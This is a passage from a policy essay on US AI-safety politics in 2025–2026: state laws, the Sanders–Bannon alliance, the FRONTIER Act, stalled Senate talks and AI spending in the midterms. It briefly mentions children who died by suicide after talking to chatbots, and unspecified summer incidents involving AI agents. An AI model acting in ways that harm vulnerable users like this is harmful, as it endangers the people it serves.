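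The older laws have drawbacks as well. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. Another way of counting, such as by the number of customers misled, could produce a far larger sum. The more serious threats to OpenAI are a court order to change how it tests its models and a demand that it surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

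The case also gives some support to transparency laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making false assurances about its safeguards, and he can do that only because the company made public statements that he could compare with its conduct. SB 53 requires every large developer to make such statements. But he also says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If so, a company with a published framework and a legal duty to report incidents was still able to keep the details from the state's chief law officer.

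### Why a bill is easier than a coalition

These compromises got further than the 2023 "middle road" alliance of banks, unions and philanthropists, which never had a common demand. Because a bill is a common demand, Wiener's supporters only had to prefer the same text to no law at all. They could disagree about how likely extinction was and what should happen after the vote. Anthropic could support the bill three weeks before the signing without joining a wider alliance.

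A governor who can veto bills also shows both sides what is achievable. To use invented numbers, suppose a strong bill would benefit safety advocates by 10 points and hurt the industry by 10, but has only a 20% chance of being signed. A weak bill would benefit the advocates by 4 points and hurt the industry by 2, and has a 90% chance of being signed.

| | Chance of becoming law | Expected gain to advocates | Expected cost to industry |
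|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bill | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Weak bill | 90% | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The two readings are hard to separate because both sides do better with the weak bill. Industry accepts it to avoid something worse, and advocates accept it because it is the best they can get. Accepting it would be a mistake for advocates only if the weak law reduced their chances of stronger laws later by more than it gained them now (1.6 in this example). Industry has a reason to compromise only while the strong bill is a real threat. SB 1047 passed both houses in 2024, so companies knew the legislature was willing to go further than SB 53.

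A bill's deadline forces people to decide. Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047, and he could not stop it by ignoring it, because a California bill becomes law if the governor does neither in time. Companies and campaigners had to declare their positions before that date, whereas members of a standing coalition can discuss their principles for years.

Hochul avoided a plain yes or no by signing the bill on lawmakers' promise to amend it later. Lawmakers could have broken that promise once she had signed, but they had a reason to keep it because they need a governor's signature on other bills every year. Amodei and Altman have no comparable way to hold each other to a promise to slow down.

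Depending on one official has a drawback, however, because opponents can concentrate their lobbying on that person, who has a state budget to balance. Newsom pointed out in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. By 2026 the financial stakes were higher. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A governor in that position may want safer AI and still hesitate to sign anything the two companies strongly oppose.

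## Do alliances between left and right represent the middle?

State laws such as SB 53 and RAISE depend on Congress allowing them. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from making such laws, but an alliance ranging from trade unions to Steve Bannon defeated the attempt. Some of its members then hoped that left and right could also agree on what governments should do about AI. The two sides have since agreed on quite a lot, but not all of it is moderate, because a bipartisan alliance can still demand a ban.

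### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The opponents had very different reasons. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors were defending their states' power to make laws. Unions wanted states to protect workers, and child-safety groups relied on state rules for online services. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate their voices. AI safety groups had just seen New York's legislature pass the RAISE Act, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*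 reports that progressives argued that states must be free to set their own restrictions.

Bannon's reasons were partly religious. Two weeks before the vote, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) quoted him calling the leaders of AI companies "the most irresponsible people" and saying they rejected Judeo-Christian beliefs and wanted eternal life, money and power. Leicht says the alliance includes people who would have had floor seats at the 2016 Democratic convention and others who would have been on the editorial board of Breitbart News, the right-wing website Bannon once ran.

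In the last days, supporters of the moratorium tried to split this alliance. On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed him. Under its terms, the moratorium would last five years, and states could keep their laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But those laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents warned that companies would use this condition to challenge almost any such law. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then led the amendment that removed the moratorium.

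Cruz had offered to protect the laws that mattered most to two of the groups opposing him. They refused because they thought the protection was worthless, so the episode doesn't show that the alliance would have survived a better offer.

The final count also overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. By November Trump was again demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025).

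### Thirty-three principles

The alliance's members had agreed on what to stop, but not on what they wanted instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave some of them a shared demand with its Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a prohibition that Tegmark offered to the heads of AI companies. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It was short enough for all of them to accept, but it did not specify who would decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build.

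*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer programme containing 33 principles, followed on 4 March 2026. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), credits it to faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions, progressive organisations and AI experts. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, Encode and Pause AI. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again. So did the economist Daron Acemoglu, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who hold very different views of what AI will be able to do.

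Most of the principles would suit an intermediate position. The signatories want powerful systems to have an off-switch, AI-generated content to carry a label, and developers to be liable for defects. They want companies to test chatbots before release for harms such as an increase in users' suicidal thoughts. They also want independent reviewers to examine any highly autonomous system before anyone develops it, unless people could clearly control it.

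Two principles go further. One repeats the Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word. The other prohibits systems that can "autonomously self-improve". That might cover some of what leading companies were doing by the summer of 2026, depending on how much human supervision a system can have and still count as autonomous.

Some principles set a goal without specifying how to reach it. The signatories agree that people should share AI's benefits broadly, which a union might take to mean higher taxes on AI companies and a free-market conservative might take to mean cheaper products. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the parts on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who had helped Beck write a book shared almost all of Sanders's fears about jobs,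 privacy and the power of technology companies, but was reluctant to call for new regulation and suspected that he and Sanders would quickly diverge on solutions.

The Declaration's principles also omit two divisive subjects, state laws and China, although defending state laws had brought the alliance together in 2025.

### What Sanders and Bannon want

The disagreement over China became public on 15 September 2026, when the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes an audience of nearly 300. The speakers and guests included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

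Bannon spoke directly after Sanders. Both attacked the power of technology executives, and Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Curi (2026) observed in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers agreed more on the need for stronger safeguards than on what those safeguards should be. The table compares the two men's demands, including those Sanders made elsewhere and those Bannon endorsed by signing the Declaration.

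| Subject | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pause advanced AI until federal rules are in place | Slow development down |
| Superintelligence | Ban it permanently | Ban it until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Who should act | Congress, by passing a law | The president, by executive action |
| Regulator | A new cabinet department | A national regulator |
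| China | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No American chips, technology or knowledge for China, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |
| AI companies | Break up the largest, and punish those that violate the ban | Tougher restrictions, mostly unspecified |

Sanders's demands are more detailed because he had a bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled eight days after the assembly. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

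The bill is stricter than its name suggests because its definition covers any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. Many researchers would call such a system AGI rather than superintelligence, and a court might decide that some existing models already qualify. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

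#### Two answers to the same objection

Sanders and Bannon are both answering the most common argument against slowing down, which is that China would overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made this argument against a moratorium that same week. Sanders would get China to stop as well, while Bannon would deprive China of what it needs to catch up, so that Americans could take their time.

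The two answers overlap on export controls, which Sanders and Casar also want as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad. Amodei, too, wants to limit chip exports while negotiating. But a treaty needs inspectors, and probably some shared technical knowledge of how to detect a forbidden training run. Bannon wants to end exchanges of knowledge with China, so his quarantine would make Sanders's treaty harder to verify. An official could please both men by restricting chips, but would then have to choose between the quarantine and the treaty.

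Sanders and Bannon also disagree about who should act, and neither man's approach looked likely to succeed. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Bannon thought Congress would take too long. But creating a national regulator normally requires a law, and the day before the assembly Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) notes that Bannon blames technology companies for the president's refusal to regulate. Sanders was asking for a law from a Congress he described as "asleep at the wheel", and for a treaty from a president whose ignorance of AI he called embarrassing.

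### The data-centre bill

Six months earlier, on 25 March, Sanders had tried a different way to slow AI down. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passed "comprehensive AI legislation" that expressly ended it, according to the bill's text as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That legislation would have to make AI safe, spread its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

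The bill would be a crude safety measure. It would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training more dangerous models in the data centres they already had. It would also block data centres meant to serve hospitals along with those meant for frontier models.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the 2023 pause letter and remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in support of the bill. However, Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei had set a similar condition. The bill would halt American AI data center construction whatever China did.

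Some people in AI safety were uneasy about their new allies. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* complains that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective". The bill would use extensive export controls to keep AI development from moving abroad, but its sponsors did not say how to reach a treaty. Transformer's larger worry was that people who fear catastrophe had become "a very junior partner" in a movement concerned mainly with jobs, electricity bills and the environment. At the announcement, Sanders talked at length about extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe deepfakes, immigration enforcement and the cost of electricity.

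Ocasio-Cortez's later statement gives some support to this worry. When she introduced the House version on 24 June, her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) began with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes. The distrust was mutual. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

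One of Transformer's readers argued that safety advocates had misjudged their opportunity. The reader thought people believe Sanders about extinction because he also takes their electricity bills seriously, and that safety advocates should therefore offer the populist left something in return for its support. Sanders's next bill gives this argument some support. In September he and Casar made loss of control its central concern, which would be surprising if extinction were already disappearing from left-wing politics. But that was one 85-year-old senator's choice, and Transformer was asking what would happen after he handed over to Ocasio-Cortez.

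### Breadth is not moderation

Most of the case for treating the alliance between Sanders and Bannon as the middle comes from confusing two scales. Their average position from left to right would be centrist, but on a scale from no AI rules to a permanent ban on superintelligence, their average would be very strict rules.

In the examples so far, cross-party support and moderate policy do not always go together. The Trahan–Obernolte draft had a sponsor from each party and proposed an intermediate policy. SB 53 was also intermediate, though a Democrat wrote it and a Democratic governor signed it. The call to prohibit superintelligence has prominent supporters on both left and right, but a ban is not an intermediate policy. Both sponsors of the permanent ban belong to the progressive left.

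The July 2025 alliance doesn't fit on the second scale. Its members agreed that states should be allowed to regulate AI, and a state could use that freedom to pass a weak disclosure law or attempt a ban.

A defender of the Declaration could reply that its ban is a kind of middle position, because it is conditional and applies only to superintelligence. Signatories don't have to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Bannon told the assembly "We're not doomers", which may accurately describe his beliefs. How moderate the policy is depends on how soon its condition could be met. Many of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, so a broad consensus that superintelligence is safe could take decades to form. Until then, the policy would resemble the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

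Moderates can still use the alliance. They could ask its members to support a bill with independent oversight, chatbot testing and developer liability, and to leave superintelligence for a separate vote. The unions and churches might well agree. Pause AI and MIRI would have to decide whether such a law was a first step or a distraction.

### Which demands have a majority

The organisers offer a different defence, that most Americans agree with them. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The table compares its main results with the demands of the alliance and its best-known members.

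| Demand | Support in the poll | Does the result cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control before speed | 8 to 1 in favour | Yes |
| Protecting children from manipulative AI | 73% | Yes |
| Making AI companies legally responsible for harm | 72% | Yes, but not the Declaration's criminal penalties for executives |
| Prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe | 69% | Mostly, for the Statement and the Declaration |
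| Banning superintelligence permanently | No main result | No |
| Pausing all advanced AI, or halting new data centres | No main result | No |
| A treaty with China, or a technological quarantine | No main result | No |

The reply is strongest for child protection and liability, where the alliances' demands are close to the poll questions, and weaker for superintelligence. A voter who would accept a government laboratory's tests as proof of safety agrees with the 69%, but under the Declaration she would also have to wait for scientific consensus and strong public support. Sanders's ban is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, so he can't count her as a supporter.

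The survey's method could also have raised the figures. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, which at least prevents them from agreeing with everything. But the result then depends on how attractive the alternative is, and the institute summarises it as an "AI race focused on human replacement", which few people would choose. Pairing the ban with compulsory audits would have tested whether voters prefer the alliance's policy to a moderate one.

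The ban would not be an intermediate policy even if the polling were perfectly accurate. If 69% of voters do want superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, most voters are closer to the pessimists' policy than to the moderates' on that question.

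## What happened in Congress and the 2026 elections?

The members of Congress who worked across party lines on AI safety in 2026 mostly wanted audits, incident reports, government testing and other measures milder than a ban on superintelligence. Obernolte and Trahan had a bill in the House, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had one in the Senate, and Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led private talks on another. None of these efforts had produced a law by early December, although AI had become a leading issue in a national election.

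### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They therefore split it up. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the rules for frontier AI in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

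The duties grow with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Each row of the table lists duties that apply in addition to those in the rows above.

| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the government |
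| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets government requirements, and undergo an audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access |

The duty on very large developers goes further than any of the state laws. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company keeps its own promises, but the federal verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier expects a model to save 1,000 lives through better medicine and sees a 1% chance that it helps someone kill 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives, so the model passes.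 A verifier who put the chance at 3% would expect a loss of 1,500 lives and fail the model. The bill would therefore leave verifiers to decide how dangerous a model is while people still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension only on fresh findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. This would give the government a conditional pause that no company could cancel by rewriting its own policy. It would also protect companies, because no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any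 other way.

Ordinary violations could cost a company $1 million a day, so ignoring its framework for 30 days could cost it $30 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, audits, and incident reports, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and apply their general laws to AI companies. The broader June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, with audits of the largest companies every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed that freeze, according to Broadband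 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The narrower version won over some critics. Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI, whom the June draft had worried, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) suggested that the bill might not entirely satisfy either safety advocates or big technology companies. But it quoted Yampolskiy, who is close to the pessimistic pole and doubts that anyone can control superintelligence permanently, calling this intermediate bill a "positive step".

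### Two attempts in the Senate

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. After the agent incidents of the summer, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Solender mentions no limit on state laws in their bill. If the bill has none, companies would get less from it than from the FRONTIER Act. That would suit Hawley, one of the Republican populists who, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, were reluctant to give AI companies anything like a win.

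The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, seemed more likely to succeed because John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took part. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes senators discussing whether to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The senators also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge this in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

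Republican leaders were therefore negotiating over a duty of care two years after Newsom vetoed one in California. But the negotiators had not agreed how far the bill should go. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had made her concerns public. Three days later, Trump said that existing law gave the government the tools it needed, which suggested he would not sign a bill.

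By 16 September there was almost no chance of a law before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could now vote only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the new Congress. Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

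| Proposal | Main duties | State laws | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits and outside verification, with emergency suspensions | No new state duties in the areas it covers | Preemption |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal assessment and monitoring of AI systems | No limit reported | Leaders did not schedule a vote |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Proof of reasonable precautions, and government testing | No enforcement of state laws on certain risks | How far to go, and Trump's opposition |

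The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to delay. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, publicly demanded action "immediately", but WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats appeared ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. For the same reason, Republicans should have wanted a deal while they still controlled both chambers, but they disagreed among themselves, and a bill that Trump would not sign was worth little to them.

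### The letter of 16 September

While the talks were failing, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a shared list of demands, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which works to strengthen marriage and family life. Bores, Kokotajlo and MIRI's Malo Bourgon signed as individuals. They called the risks "plausibly existential" and set three minimum conditions for any federal law:

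- The government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators examine advanced models, and companies can't opt out.
- States remain free to go further than the federal rules.

This was closer to a coalition than the 2023 "middle road" alliance was, because the groups publicly made the same demand. Their reasons differed. According to the WYSO article, a fellow of the Institute for Family Studies had told NPR in June that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies to account. He therefore had conservative reasons to protect state laws.

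Calling the demands a minimum made it easier for radicals to sign. Bourgon's institute wants a worldwide halt, and the letter doesn't prevent him from asking for one later. But a company that met all three conditions would have no assurance that the signatories would stop asking for more, so it would have less reason to agree to them.

The FRONTIER Act already met much of the list. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and audits would be mandatory for the larger developers. The main gap was preemption. Obernolte and Trahan had already spared many laws that matter to child-safety groups, the kind of exemption that might have saved the deal in the earlier bargaining example. Loyalty to those allies therefore only partly explains the letter's stance on state laws. The signatories may also have valued the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois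 for their own sake, or expected better terms after the election.

Labour was harder to satisfy. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had said of the June draft that any attempt to limit states' ability to protect workers was "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The federation did not sign the September letter.

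### The money in the midterms

Two rival political funding networks tried to influence who would write the next bill. Public First supports stricter regulation, and Leading the Future wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit compared their results a few days after the vote on 3 November.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Andreessen, Brockman and other technology figures |
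| Spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Successful candidates for Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Share successful | 59% | 85%, or up to 90% if it won both uncalled races |

Together they spent about $117 million, less than the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC ($166 million) and roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk spent ($445 million).

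#### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 40% chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 would have won without its spending. If Public First's 17 candidates each had a 45% chance without help, an average of seven or eight would have won anyway, so ten victories might include two or three that depended on its spending. To measure the effect, researchers would need forecasts made before the spending began, or similar races in which neither group spent anything.

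The national result also affected both records, because Democrats won so many seats that a group could improve its win rate just by backing more Democrats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. This is compatible with 41 wins out of 48 if most of the wins came in races that were never in doubt.

Bores lost the June Democratic primary in Manhattan even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million to defeat him. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither group had spent anything. The victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and after protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, more than three times what the group had spent on the race. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor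 the group had named, later distanced himself from it.

In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her loss in a heavily Republican state was one of the year's biggest surprises. The election went so badly for Republicans that her defeat is weak evidence about any one donor or issue, though Public First's supporters might take it as voters' judgment on AI.

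Winning candidates do not always side with their donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. Even so, money can buy access, and a group that only wants to stop or weaken a bill needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it.

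#### Is either group moderate?

Public First's policy is moderate, since it promotes regulation rather than a halt, and its funders include a frontier AI company. Its winning candidates include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. But a moderate group can still bargain hard. Its co-founder Brad Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against Trahan's June draft even though that was also an intermediate proposal.

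Leading the Future is harder to place. It accepts some federal rules, so it does not quite belong at the accelerationist pole, and its spokesman has called for "a broad coalition for action". But a group can call for a coalition and still spend money to defeat people who might join it. A fair test would be whether it supports the original FRONTIER Act, which would give companies a national standard in return for audits and verification.

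### A mandate for what?

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. Politicians now have good reason to think they can lose votes over AI.

The poll is a poor guide to which law voters want, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters could give the same answer because they were angry about electricity bills, feared losing control of superintelligence, or wanted more data centres built. The ballot measures are clearer evidence, but they concern local data centres rather than frontier models, and an audit law would not help people who object to noise and water use.

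### Democrats rewrite the bill

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

In November, a group of House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members, about 6% of the House. They want to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, which is close to a definition of the intermediate position. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails or is compromised. The caucus gives moderates in Congress a lasting organisation, though members have not committed to voting together. Its aims overlap with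 those of a separate bipartisan caucus for small AI businesses, founded in September, which also wants to work on a federal framework.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version without his agreement. The original bill set a limit that states could not exceed in the areas it covered. Trahan's version would set a minimum instead, letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without Obernolte.

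Her change to preemption meets the September letter's main outstanding demand. Advocates who waited for the election therefore got a better draft, but they may have lost the Republican co-author whose support made the earlier draft a compromise.

A floor is also hard to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require audits twice as often as the federal law but set lower penalties. A company could argue that the state law was weaker overall, and courts might take years to decide.

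Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of safeguards is in place, and Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes government-led testing. A Democratic majority therefore does not guarantee majority support for Trahan's bill.

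### Counting the votes

Most bills need only a simple majority in the House but 60 votes in the Senate. If the president vetoes a bill, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill. The House range allows for three seats that were still undecided.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if Trump does not veto | 218 | 60 |
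| Republicans needed | 0 | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 28–31 | 11 |

House Democrats could lose 41 of their own members and still pass the bill, but to override a veto they would need up to 31 Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who voted no. Three of the original FRONTIER Act's first six sponsors were Republicans. An override would be harder still in the Senate, where a quarter of Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party.

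Without Trump's signature, a bill would therefore need the votes of seven more senators and about 30 more House Republicans to become law. His administration wants federal rules to displace state ones, so he is more likely to sign a bill with strong preemption. He also signed the September accord, in which the companies accepted that Congress might later write some of its steps into law, but neither fact commits him to signing a bill.

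Preemption also affects the vote count in the Senate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 Democrats and three Republicans would vote for a floor, while 40 Democrats and 22 Republicans would vote for a single national standard. The floor would fail with 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, even though nearly the whole majority party supported it. The national standard would pass with 62, even though more than a quarter of Democrats opposed it. Neither would have the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

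Large cross-party majorities are still possible. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the rules for federal permits and protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. The bill had not yet passed, but that margin would be enough to override a veto. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Neither measure requires Congress to decide whether California or the federal government should supervise frontier AI.

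*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December between three people with opposed views on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. All three thought AI needed more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah whose AI safety bill failed after the White House opposed it, would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said companies wanted consistency rather than preemption for its own sake. He pointed out that some states require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information they can use to do so.

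Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. States would then have less reason to add rules, and companies would come closer to a single standard. For frontier AI, this would probably mean at least requiring audits, as Illinois does. Even if every Democrat agreed, four Republican senators would also have to accept that requirement.
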